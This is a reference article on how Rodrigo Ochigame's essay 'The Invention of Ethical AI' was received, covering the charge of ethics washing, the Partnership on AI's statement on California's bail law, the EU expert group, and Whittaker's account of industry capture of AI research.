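# How Rodrigo Ochigame's "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" was received, and the debate on ethics washing

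## What Ochigame and Wagner argued

AI ethics includes all research and advocacy on the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), whoever funds it. It grew fast in the second half of the 2010s. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two of them from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Technology companies wrote some of the best-known statements and also funded university research and conferences on AI ethics. Critics accused the companies of ethics washing, which means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct.

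In a short 2018 chapter, Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued that ethics was taking the place of law. In December 2019, The Intercept published *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* by Rodrigo Ochigame, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ochigame went further than Wagner, arguing that companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products, and offered private emails and meetings as evidence.

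### Ito, Epstein and the $27 million fund

Ochigame worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In January 2017, several donors set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with the Media Lab and a Harvard centre as its academic homes, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, gave $10 million each; the Knight Foundation gave $5 million; and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which Ochigame disclosed in the essay.

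In August 2019 Ito apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking of girls. The money went to the Media Lab and to companies Ito backed. VentureBeat reported that Ethan Zuckerman, the director of MIT's Center for Civic Media, resigned in response. Ochigame stopped working for Ito immediately after the apology, and Ito later gave up his posts at MIT and Harvard. The scandal prompted the essay, but the essay's argument depends little on it.

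### Three ways to regulate a technology

Ochigame began with the technology company scandals of 2018, when reporters revealed a breach of private data on more than 50 million Facebook users, Google's contract to supply the Pentagon with computer vision software, Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police departments, and similar deals by Microsoft and IBM. Thousands of employees protested, and grassroots campaigns demanded laws against some uses of the technology. Ochigame argued in The Intercept that the companies tried to shift the discussion to voluntary principles and technical fixes. Google published "responsible practices" in June, and Facebook and IBM announced software that searches for bias in machine-learning systems. The timing fits this account only roughly, since Microsoft issued its principles in January, two months before the first scandal Ochigame lists.

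To describe what the companies wanted, Ochigame distinguished three ways of regulating a given technology:

1. No legal regulation: ethical principles stay voluntary.
2. Moderate regulation: the law encourages or requires technical adjustments that do not conflict much with profits.
3. Restrictive regulation: the law curbs or bans use of the technology.

Companies tend to support no law or a moderate one and oppose a restrictive one, because only a restrictive law threatens the market itself. Ochigame added that a large company may prefer a moderate law to none, since it can pay for specialist compliance teams more easily than a smaller competitor can.

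The debate over facial recognition illustrates all the positions. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California, and Somerville in Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for less restrictive legislation that would require adjustments such as tests for bias. These tests can show whether the software misidentifies one racial group more often than another, but not whether police should be scanning faces at all. A system that recognised everybody equally well would pass the test and would worry opponents of surveillance more.

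Ochigame argued that funded research supports the companies' preference for a moderate law, because such a law needs some technical content, and academic work on "fairness" and "bias" provides it under a university's name. The companies' initiatives often cited research that the MIT-Harvard fund had helped finance. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. The fund also sponsored a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Ochigame listed research institutes that had company funding or leaders with company ties, including Data & Society, New York University's AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

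Ochigame saw the same pattern in military work. In 2019 the Pentagon's innovation board, led by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, recommended ethical principles for AI. It cited the ethics groups at Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as academics the fund had sponsored. The board allowed for systems that are "permissibly and justifiably biased" against enemy combatants. Ochigame objected that this conception of ethics ruled out a ban on drones for targeted killing.

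### The Partnership's statement on California's bail law

The first-hand evidence concerns one document. California's Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10) replaced cash bail with risk assessment software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained that the law required every county to use a tool to sort each arrested person into low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime before trial. The Judicial Council of California, which writes rules for the state's courts, published draft rules on the use of these assessments and asked for comments by 14 December 2018.

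In November the staff of the Partnership on AI asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement. Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind had founded the Partnership in 2016, and its members also included universities and non-profits. The staff wrote that "there is room to impact this legislation". Ochigame quoted this message in The Intercept as evidence that the Partnership was trying to influence law, although it denied being a lobbying organisation. The message alone is weak evidence, because the Judicial Council had asked the public for comments and the EFF responded to the same request.

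The statement's content is a better ground for complaint. Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not adopt risk assessment tools, with or without corrections for bias. The tools are trained on records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which are poor measures of what people do. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the records overstate that group's risk, the software recommends more detention, and those detentions become part of the next set of records. In December one colleague wrote to Ito and others that the Partnership's draft would "validate" the tools by "emphasizing the issue as a technical one". Another feared "legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". A third, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in mind, wrote, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power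 in PAI."

Outside the Partnership, a coalition that included Black Lives Matter and the prison-abolition group Critical Resistance was fighting the expansion of jails and rejected the idea that any such tool could account for bias. Ochigame disclosed having volunteered with Critical Resistance.

The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ochigame proposed that academic and non-profit members should "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested moving the money the lab spent on the Partnership to groups doing more substantial work on prediction in criminal justice. Ochigame thought Ito was free to do this because the Knight Foundation largely supported the MIT-Harvard fund, while conceding that most of the money came from technology investors. According to GeekWire, Knight gave $5 million of the fund's $27 million, so the argument for Ito's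 independence was weaker than Ochigame suggested.

Ito agreed with the criticism but stayed. He had just heard from David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, who proposed that search and social media companies regulate themselves through a private body like the one that oversees Wall Street securities firms. Ito replied that he had doubts about self-regulation and gave the Partnership as an example, writing that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that seem to work badly, such as risk scores for bail. In January 2019, Ochigame and colleagues joined a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership. According to Ochigame's report in The Intercept, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both claimed that their initial intentions had been nobler. Before the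 meeting, Ito had written that the Partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Neither man answered requests for comment.

Ito had already made his doubts public, although in the emails he sounds as if he were confiding a secret. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard half of the fund, lists *Interventions over Predictions*, a 2018 conference paper he wrote with Chelsea Barabas and others on reframing the ethical debate about risk assessment. In November 2018 he gave a lecture at Harvard titled *The Limits of Ethical A.I.* (Ito, 2018). Ochigame argued that Ito risked nothing by such candour. Ito voiced moral concerns to executives in a friendly way while asking them for money, and the criticism itself could help to open a business relationship.

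The Partnership on AI's April 2019 report was tougher than Ochigame's essay suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the Partnership reported that an overwhelming majority of the experts it consulted thought current tools "not ready for decisions to incarcerate human beings". It advised policymakers either to avoid using the tools for such decisions or to find ways to meet ten requirements. Ochigame quoted the topics of those requirements and the sentence in which many experts say that no court can justly detain a person on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called that sentence a "meek concession" and did not mention the advice to avoid the tools.

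The full text of the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* supports part of the complaint. Members disagreed about whether better tools might one day justify detention without a hearing, and the Partnership thought it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically. The Media Lab researchers did not want the report to leave room for such uses. But Ochigame quoted only colleagues' descriptions of the draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much the text changed between December and April, and the objections may have had more effect than the objectors believed.

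Ochigame's explanation for the concession was that none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial risk tools, so they lost nothing by making it. That is plausible, but it weakens the episode as evidence that companies were protecting their products. Perhaps they were protecting the general idea that technical standards make bans unnecessary. No email in the essay shows a company asking for a softer text. The law did not take effect in 2019 because a referendum campaign with bail-industry money had put it on hold, as the Partnership on AI noted. But the Judicial Council was still defending the courts' option to use such tools in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025).

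### From one laboratory to a field

Ochigame witnessed the staff's request, the emails, the meeting with Suleyman and Ito's refusal to leave. In The Intercept, Ochigame also drew the much broader conclusions that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" fits the technology lobby's agenda, and that scholars now had to prove their relevance to "a field conjured by a corporate lobby". Ochigame gave no count of papers, grants or policy positions, so "most" is one well-placed person's judgement.

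Ochigame traced research on algorithmic fairness to a 2012 paper by Microsoft computer scientists and interviewed its lead author, Cynthia Dwork, in 2017. Dwork had long cared about discriminatory advertising. According to Ochigame, she said Microsoft managers encouraged the work because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft declined to comment. The interview is direct evidence of a commercial motive behind an influential line of research, but Dwork's moral concern came first, and Ochigame accepted that her intentions were honest.

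Ochigame also conceded that part of the research was "useful and nuanced", singling out work by humanists and social scientists, and said that the lobby had succeeded regardless of what individuals intended. According to Green, some readers still objected that the essay oversimplified a broad movement.

Records of the same institutions give that objection some support. The AI Now Institute, which Ochigame listed as partly company-funded, joined six other groups in submitting critical comments to California's Judicial Council (AI Now Institute, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40*, 2018). The groups argued that a risk score can only show that a defendant resembles a riskier group, and that a court must ask whether this particular person needs to be in jail. The MIT-Harvard fund also paid for more than discussion of fairness. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the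 fund for its donors, reported that a grant helped the ACLU of Massachusetts campaign for eight local bans on face surveillance, the restrictive option in Ochigame's own scheme. Media Lab and Berkman Klein researchers also helped draft a letter urging Massachusetts legislators to investigate pretrial risk assessment more thoroughly. A defender of Ochigame could reply that, according to the same evaluation, advocacy groups received only 5% of the money, while academic institutions received 80%.

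### Wagner on ethics in place of law

Wagner worked from public statements rather than inside knowledge. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), Wagner argued that policymakers agree they must do something about technology but are confused about what to do. Ethics then looks like a concrete option that is softer and easier than legislation. Wagner wrote that "ethics" had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", but aimed this criticism at the political use of ethical frameworks, not at the many people who "think long and hard" about them.

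The corporate example comes from a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She accepted no responsibility for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government. Wagner saw in this a tension between acting ethically and acting legally, arguing that a company can use a commitment to go beyond the law as an opportunity to ignore it.

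Governments blurred the line as well. The European Commission had announced that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already binding. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. The guidelines would also build on a list of principles by the EU's ethics advisers, who had added sustainability and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. Wagner called the result "potential fundamental rights". Nobody can claim them in court, and the Commission threatened stricter regulation without saying when it would act or what the law would contain. Companies would probably have to violate the principles often and publicly before the Commission made them binding. Someone who wanted strong rights might then wonder whether breaking the guidelines was the ethical thing to do.

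Wagner took both terms in the chapter's subtitle from others. A footnote credits "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. "Ethics shopping" comes from the same EU advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, in their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). They warned that a patchwork of regulation could lead developers to move AI work to regions with lower ethical standards. Wagner applied the term to a setting where many ethical frameworks were available, and it has come to mean choosing the least demanding one, which developers can do without relocating.

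### Metzinger and the missing red lines

The Commission's guidelines appeared in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, denounced them although he belonged to the group of 52 experts who wrote them. According to his account in Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appeared in the final text. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) objected that some situations offer no ethically acceptable trade-off.

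The group's membership makes this credible. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies, or 26 including lobbying associations, and only four specialists in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented a consumer organisation in the group, also said that industry dominated it and named the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope as someone who had worked to remove the red lines. The Digitaleurope head did not comment. But academics also pressed for cuts. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the warnings in a section on long-term risks remained, and the section was then removed.

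Metzinger's idea of ethics washing centres on delay. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to postpone or avoid regulation. His example was Facebook's $7.5 million gift for an AI ethics centre in Munich. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that the centre had no obligation to Facebook and that outcomes matter more than motives. The EU group was a more concrete case of delay. It was supposed to advise on legislation as well as write ethics guidelines, but in November 2018 it suspended the discussion of legislation for fear of finishing the guidelines late.

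In his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but said they were still the best document of their kind in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped with some of the unsuccessful drafting, shared Metzinger's disappointment. A year later, two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

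### Wagner's six criteria and the Partnership

In response to such cases, Wagner proposed six criteria as a minimum standard for approaches to technology design, whether framed as ethics or human rights. An approach must meet all six to count as "thick"; anything less is "thin". Wagner judged that neither DeepMind nor the Commission's AI guidelines had dealt with many of the criteria, while the EU's data protection law came much closer. Neither Wagner nor Ochigame applied the criteria to the Partnership on AI. The application in the table is this reference's own and uses only what Ochigame reported.

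| Wagner's criterion | What Ochigame reported | Where the essay is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early and regular participation by all relevant stakeholders | Staff invited academic members to contribute; a colleague held that non-profits had no power | Whether staff consulted defendants or the coalition against jail expansion |
| 2. External, independent oversight | Nothing | Whether any outsider could review the Partnership's work |
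| 3. Transparent procedures that show the reasons for decisions | Staff responded to criticism in the final version | Who settled the wording, and why |
| 4. A stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for the selection | A list of "minimum requirements", many of them technical | The reasons for choosing these |
| 5. Ethics must not replace fundamental or human rights | Conditions for using the tools, where the coalition wanted none used; a sentence on individual hearings | Whether members debated defendants' constitutional rights |
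| 6. A clear statement of how commitments relate to existing law, especially in a conflict | Nothing | Any rule for such a conflict |

On this evidence, the Partnership on AI does badly on participation and arguably on rights, gets half a mark for its list, and cannot be graded on the other criteria. Other sources change this assessment slightly. VentureBeat reported that more than half of the 80 members were non-profits and that 30 to 40 organisations had helped draft and edit the report, but also that a Partnership researcher declined to name the contributors, which was not very transparent. On rights, the Partnership did warn that the tools raise serious concerns under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

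Wagner's criteria don't address parts of Ochigame's critique because most of them concern how an ethics body works, whereas Ochigame objected to what the Partnership recommended. Even with independent overseers, published reasons and seats for former defendants, the Partnership could still propose better data for a tool that Ochigame wanted kept out of court. Wagner held that law and ethics "exist in parallel" and can both improve technology, so long as ethics does not replace rights. On that view, a test for telling good ethics work from bad is useful. Ochigame wrote in The Intercept that no defensible claim to ethics can sidestep "the urgency of legally enforceable restrictions" on mass surveillance and systemic violence. In Ochigame's view, until legislatures pass such restrictions, even well-conducted moral deliberation about computing will remain secondary to profit.

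## The case that the essay was right about industry influence

Some prominent critics of the technology industry thought Ochigame was right. Safiya Noble, known for her research on racial and gender bias in search engines, called the essay "All the way correct and worth the time to read" in December 2019, as Green recorded. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes pointed to the passage in which Ito advised Eric Schmidt on which academic ethicists Schmidt's foundation should fund. Downes was sure that this happens all the time, in other fields as well as ethics.

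Reactions like these suggest that the essay matched what people already suspected, but they don't confirm its claims. Ochigame's defenders needed other witnesses for that, and several came forward over the next few years.

### Evidence from outside the Media Lab

Green treated the essay as testimony about ethics washing. He discussed it alongside Metzinger's account of the EU expert group, calling Metzinger's "particularly striking" and Ochigame's "particularly pointed". Metzinger's account supports Ochigame's because they took part in separate groups, one founded by companies and the other by the European Commission, and both described a group that preferred placing conditions on a technology to banning it.

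Green also had evidence that Ochigame lacked. In 2020 the human rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, a step Ochigame had urged Ito to take in December 2018. Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Its account independently supports the Media Lab researcher who wrote that no non-profit had any power there. Green also quoted an ethnography of Silicon Valley which found it "a routine experience" at ethics events to hear people present ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. Ochigame had inferred the same motive mostly from timing and funding.

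The most direct evidence of pressure comes from Google. Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with others on the limitations and harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google tried to make the authors retract it, claiming that they had ignored recent technical advances, and later fired both women. Journalists then revealed that Google had widened its review of papers on "sensitive topics" and told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". But Gebru and Mitchell were employees, so their case doesn't show that a company has the same control over the professors it funds.

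Green was more cautious about professors. He noted that many scholars who write on technology policy and ethics have company funding and often don't disclose it. Even if the money doesn't change anyone's findings, it helps companies decide which voices and conversations become prominent.

Green also gave examples where the companies' conduct did not match their language. Microsoft had promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk, yet it invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose facial recognition supports military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank.

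### The 2022 reprint

Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the full essay in *Economies of Virtue* and praised it for "speaking out against the sordid dynamics that most only hear through whispers". According to a disclosure at the end, Ochigame declined payment from The Intercept, which counts slightly in the essay's favour given Omidyar's ties to the magazine.

The editors' theory explains why a company would pay for criticism of itself. They describe an "economy of virtue" in which companies, universities and researchers trade money, jobs and reputation. The company gets to look ethical, the university gets income and proof of its "impact", and the researcher gets a career. This exchange lasts only while the ethics research changes little, because the rewards disappear once a finding threatens the business. Their example is Gebru, but Ito's friendly criticism of executives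 also fits the theory.

Phan and colleagues didn't put all the blame on companies. Governments have withdrawn money from universities, and industry fills the gap. In Australia, where the editors work, the most prestigious grant for early-career researchers has an average success rate of 17%. The editors admitted noticing that AI ethics was "eminently fundable", though their own project began with only 9,000 Australian dollars from a national academy. They also granted that industry support had "enabled a great deal of high quality, independent scholarship", a larger concession than any in Ochigame's essay. They said they had no interest in calling out colleagues, which is a little odd because their book reprints an essay that names Ito and lists institutes by their leaders' employers.

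### Influence without instructions

Corinne Cath and Os Keyes wrote the chapter in Phan and colleagues' volume that adds most to Ochigame's account. They distinguish two ways of criticising AI. Internal critique works within existing norms, for instance by proposing codes of ethics or measures of fairness. Immanent critique, as they use the term, questions a system's premises and the business model behind it. Cath and Keyes argue that companies favour internal critique, and they use their own careers to show how this preference takes effect without anybody enforcing it.

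Cath worked with senior academics on research for large social media companies, on subjects such as the ethics of using AI to moderate content. When she suggested examining the companies' business model, which depends on collecting data about users, the academics themselves often objected. She asked several times whether the terms of the grants ruled the subject out. They always answered, in one form or another, that the money had "no strings attached" but that they would not tell the company to change its business model. Cath concluded that companies don't need to censor anyone because they seek out academics whose research agendas already suit them.

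This helps explain why Ochigame's emails contain no demands from companies. It also makes the charge harder to test, because the absence of pressure can count as a sign of subtler pressure. Cath does not name the companies or the professors, and she and Keyes describe their stories as syntheses of their experiences, not exact records.

In 2019 Keyes won a Microsoft fellowship that paid tuition and a salary for three years and let them research whatever they liked. One of their subjects was facial recognition, which they wanted to abolish. When they testified to Washington state's legislature in favour of regulating it, Microsoft opposed them. The company argued in part that it could be trusted to correct the software's biases itself, with help from diverse experts from marginalised communities. Keyes realised that this meant people like them. Ochigame had cited the same lobbying, and Keyes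 adds that even a hostile researcher could be useful to that lobbying.

The fellowship also gave Keyes priority for internships at Microsoft Research, where they met people they liked and admired, and it weakened their ties to the communities that had motivated their work. As far as Keyes could tell, nobody intended this.

Cath and Keyes rejected two simple responses to company funding. The first, refusing all of it, is easier for a tenured professor than for a student, and universities have moral problems of their own. The second, taking the money and writing what one likes, may work once or twice, until funders notice. They settled on what the political theorist Bonnie Honig calls feminist refusal, in which researchers treat both accepting and refusing as temporary tactics, decide with colleagues, and reconsider as they see the effects. Their reasoning doesn't rule out the public break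 with the Partnership on AI that Ochigame had wanted, and a laboratory as well funded as Ito's could make such a break more easily than most.

### Whittaker on data and computing power

Meredith Whittaker worked at Google from 2006 to 2019. She founded its Open Research group and co-founded the AI Now Institute before she left. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) describes industry capture, in which companies' money, data or computing power shape what researchers study and what they say about those companies.

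Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances in AI during the 2010s came primarily from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* (2021) traces her account from the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in 2012. In an interview with Phan and colleagues, she recalled that AI had been "a backwater" with a handful of researchers and small conferences in mid-tier hotels. Meanwhile, companies such as Google and Facebook had built up huge stores of data and computing infrastructure for their advertising businesses. Decades-old techniques began to perform much better when researchers applied them to these resources.

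Universities then had to turn to the companies, because departments that wanted to stay competitive in the rankings needed data and computers that the industry controlled. Firms also hired AI researchers at salaries like those of football players, and many kept their professorships while working in industry. Biometric Update also lists industry-sponsored doctoral programmes and company offices on campus among the ties. Whittaker concluded that a few firms were "startlingly well positioned" to shape what the public does and does not know about AI.

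In an extract that the sociologist Antonio Casilli sent to an academic mailing list, Whittaker wrote that companies use that position to punish dissent and to neutralise criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". She meant institutions and coalitions that focus on "so-called AI ethics" and take the industry's current form as given. She also argued that companies promote technical remedies, such as rewards for people who find bias in a system. These remedies make elite engineers the judges of what counts as bias and exclude scholars without computer science training who study race and economic power. The Media Lab researchers had made almost the same complaint about the Partnership's draft on bail.

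The "weakest critics" claim fits Cath's experience well but Keyes's badly. Microsoft paid Keyes, who wanted one of its products banned, and Google money helped support AI Now. A defender can reply with Keyes's argument that companies gain from strong critics too, but then the theory predicts that companies will fund almost anyone, and we can no longer learn much from which critics they choose.

Public money does not necessarily make researchers less dependent on industry. Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, a blog post that borrows Whittaker's title, summarised Whittaker's argument that academics who depend on industry still look impartial, that their support helps to win government funding for AI, and that most of that funding ends up back with the technology companies. In 2020 a US national commission on AI, which Whittaker described as "populated by tech executives", called for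 "democratizing" access to AI research. If researchers spend the resulting grants on the same companies' cloud services, they still depend on those companies.

Whittaker found a precedent in the Cold War, when the US military dominated much scientific research. In Whittaker's account, military influence shaped what academics produced and those who dissented were punished, and the technology industry now sidelines its critics in much the same way. This history makes it plausible that a powerful funder can skew a whole field without dictating results. It is a weaker guide to what the technology industry will do, because the military was a single funder backed by the state, while technology companies compete with one another.

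Shah raised a similar doubt, pointing out that the company most associated with large language models is OpenAI, not one of the giants, and that Anthropic and Mistral have also assembled the necessary data, computing power and talent. He also disputed the suggestion that old algorithms crowd out better research, arguing that these models are useful because they improve with more computing power and need no theoretical breakthrough. But he conceded that newcomers do nothing to reduce researchers' dependence on the industry's goodwill. Whittaker's argument about universities therefore holds despite both objections, because it requires only that frontier research be too expensive for them, regardless of which companies lead or how good their models are.

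In the extracts sent by Casilli, Whittaker urged scholars, advocates and policymakers to name capture openly, including the compromises in their own work, though she admitted that this would be uncomfortable among colleagues. She also stressed labour organising. Google had given her a platform as an internal critic but no power over decisions, which she came to see as "a containment strategy". She told Phan and colleagues that an open letter with thousands of signatures did work. It opposed Project Maven, Google's Pentagon contract for drone surveillance and targeting, and Google gave up the contract. Green noted, however, that within several years Google was aggressively pursuing new Pentagon work.

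### Grants and infrastructure

Whittaker and Ochigame both concluded that industry influence produces research that rarely threatens the companies. Both criticised the US National Science Foundation's partnership with Amazon on fairness in AI, which Ochigame described as a $20 million programme. They differed on how the influence works. Ochigame focused on grants, conference sponsorship and lobbying, while Whittaker argued that even a laboratory with no industry funding might still have to rent its computers from Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

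Which mechanism is more important probably depends on the researcher. Computer scientists who train large models need hardware that few universities own, but philosophers and sociologists mostly do not. Phan and colleagues said that their own questions required only time, not expensive equipment or large datasets. Industry is therefore more likely to influence ethicists through grants, jobs and invitations, which were Ochigame's main subject. Whittaker's account better explains why the technical research that ethicists respond to comes from so few places.

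The AI Now Institute complicates both accounts. Ochigame listed it among institutes with industry ties, noting that a Microsoft researcher had co-founded it and that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded it. Whittaker, the other co-founder, called herself "an embodied example of some of these conflicts" in her interview with Phan and colleagues, though she added that she had been subverting them by moving significant Google money to critical work outside the company. As the institute's faculty director, she still worried about angering the university's donors, because the institute's younger researchers needed jobs. So Ochigame was right that the ties mattered to people inside. Yet the institute later published one of the harshest versions of the thesis. *Artificial Power*, which cites Whittaker's essay, holds that the logic of a few dominant firms has "not just co-opted but constituted"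 AI as a field.

After Google dismissed her, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and other foundations, as Biometric Update reported. She still depends on donors, but these donors don't sell AI. She planned to turn to other philanthropists if the institute's research antagonised a funder.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics have extended the argument beyond ethics research, objecting to universities adopting AI products as well as taking the industry's money. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, compares universities' acceptance of AI companies' claims with their earlier acceptance of the tobacco and petroleum industries' logic. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, pointed out that tobacco companies had cited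 university research they subsidised as proof that their products were healthy. Her co-author Iris van Rooij warned, in an article reposted by Digital Humanities Now, that industry funding of AI research creates a similar risk of distorting scientific knowledge.

Whittaker's concern with infrastructure has spread in the same way. AlgoSoc's *When Big Tech rules universities* (2026) reports on a conference panel about universities that already depend on large companies' cloud services and are now adding those companies' AI tools. It treats this dependence as a threat to academic freedom as well as to privacy and security. Such a university may need a company's cooperation to teach and store its files, even if none of its staff study AI.

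Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) quotes Lisa Herzog and colleagues, who define ethics washing as companies co-opting ethicists to seem more ethical than they probably are, with the result that the research does not significantly affect what the companies do. This definition focuses on researchers, as Ochigame had focused on Ito. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, focuses on the company instead, and describes ethics washing as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". This account draws on Green, among others, and not directly on Ochigame.

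## The case that the essay treated a varied field as one

Green reports that three people who worked on the ethics of technology, Kate Darling, Greg Epstein and Caroline Sinders, found Ochigame's essay oversimplified and thought it left out many of the people behind the field. Darling studies how people relate to robots and worked at the Media Lab, as Ochigame had. In 2012 she presented a paper on legal protection for social robots. Greg Epstein (not the financier Jeffrey Epstein) is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT and wrote about technology ethics for TechCrunch. Sinders is a designer and artist who researches machine learning and online harassment.

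Their complaint alone doesn't refute the essay. Ochigame made a claim about most of the well-funded work and conceded that some research was useful, so the essay could leave out many good people and still be right about where the money went.

Two other scholars disagreed with the objection. Lilly Irani, who studies technology work at the University of California, San Diego, answered that "AI ethics is not a movement", as Green quotes her. If she is right, the people Ochigame left out share a subject but not necessarily a cause, and criticism of the corporate part need not apply to the rest. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton sociologist who wrote *Race After Technology*, remarked that many critics of the industry do not call their work "ethical AI". On her view, the essay was about other people and so did not misdescribe those critics.

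Benjamin's defence works only if Ochigame distinguished the corporate label from the wider field, and the essay's wording on this point is careless. In The Intercept, Ochigame put "ethical AI" in quotation marks when describing the companies' discourse, but called AI ethics, without quotation marks, "a field that barely existed before 2017". The next sentence describes scholars proving their relevance to "a field conjured by a corporate lobby". Darling and the others could fairly take those sentences to be about them.

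### The field before 2017

Ochigame acknowledged "a handful of papers" on fairness from earlier years, but wrote that past AI researchers had been largely uninterested in ethics. The evidence was a joke that a former colleague attributed to Marvin Minsky, MIT's AI pioneer, who defined an ethicist as someone who objects to whatever you have in mind. Other people at MIT took the subject more seriously. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about the moral consequences of automation by 1950. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the early chatbot ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that people should not hand some decisions to computers even if computers can make them.

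Philosophers called such work computer ethics long before technology companies needed a name for it. Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, place early concerns about AI within that field. They searched Google Scholar for titles that combine "ethics" or "ethical" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence", starting from 1985, when Deborah Johnson published a textbook on computer ethics and James Moor published an influential essay defining it. This search misses relevant work whose titles use other terms.

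One such work is "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. They distinguished bias that a system takes from society, bias that arises from technical constraints, and bias that emerges when people use a system in a setting its designers did not foresee. Their examples included airline reservation systems whose rules for ranking flights favoured the airlines that had built them. They proposed that designers treat freedom from bias as one standard for a good system. Ochigame associated the idea of correcting bias through better design with the companies' preference for moderate regulation, but the idea was two decades old when the Partnership on AI began.

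Computer scientists also worked on fairness before the companies' campaign. In 2008, researchers at Pisa published a method for detecting discrimination in the rules that software extracts from data. The 2012 paper that Ochigame credited to Microsoft computer scientists had five authors, two of them professors at the University of Toronto. In December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a large machine-learning conference, and more workshops followed in each of the next three years. The conference that Ochigame described as a creation of the MIT-Harvard fund and its co-sponsors first met in February 2018. By then the community had been meeting for more than three years, and the sponsors paid to enlarge it.

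Industry was involved in these precedents too, though. Hardt worked at IBM when he helped to organise the first workshop, and he co-wrote the 2012 paper. Ochigame also knew that the subject had a history, and in January 2020, a month after the essay, published "The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness", which follows attempts to settle questions of fairness by calculation from the seventeenth century to the present.

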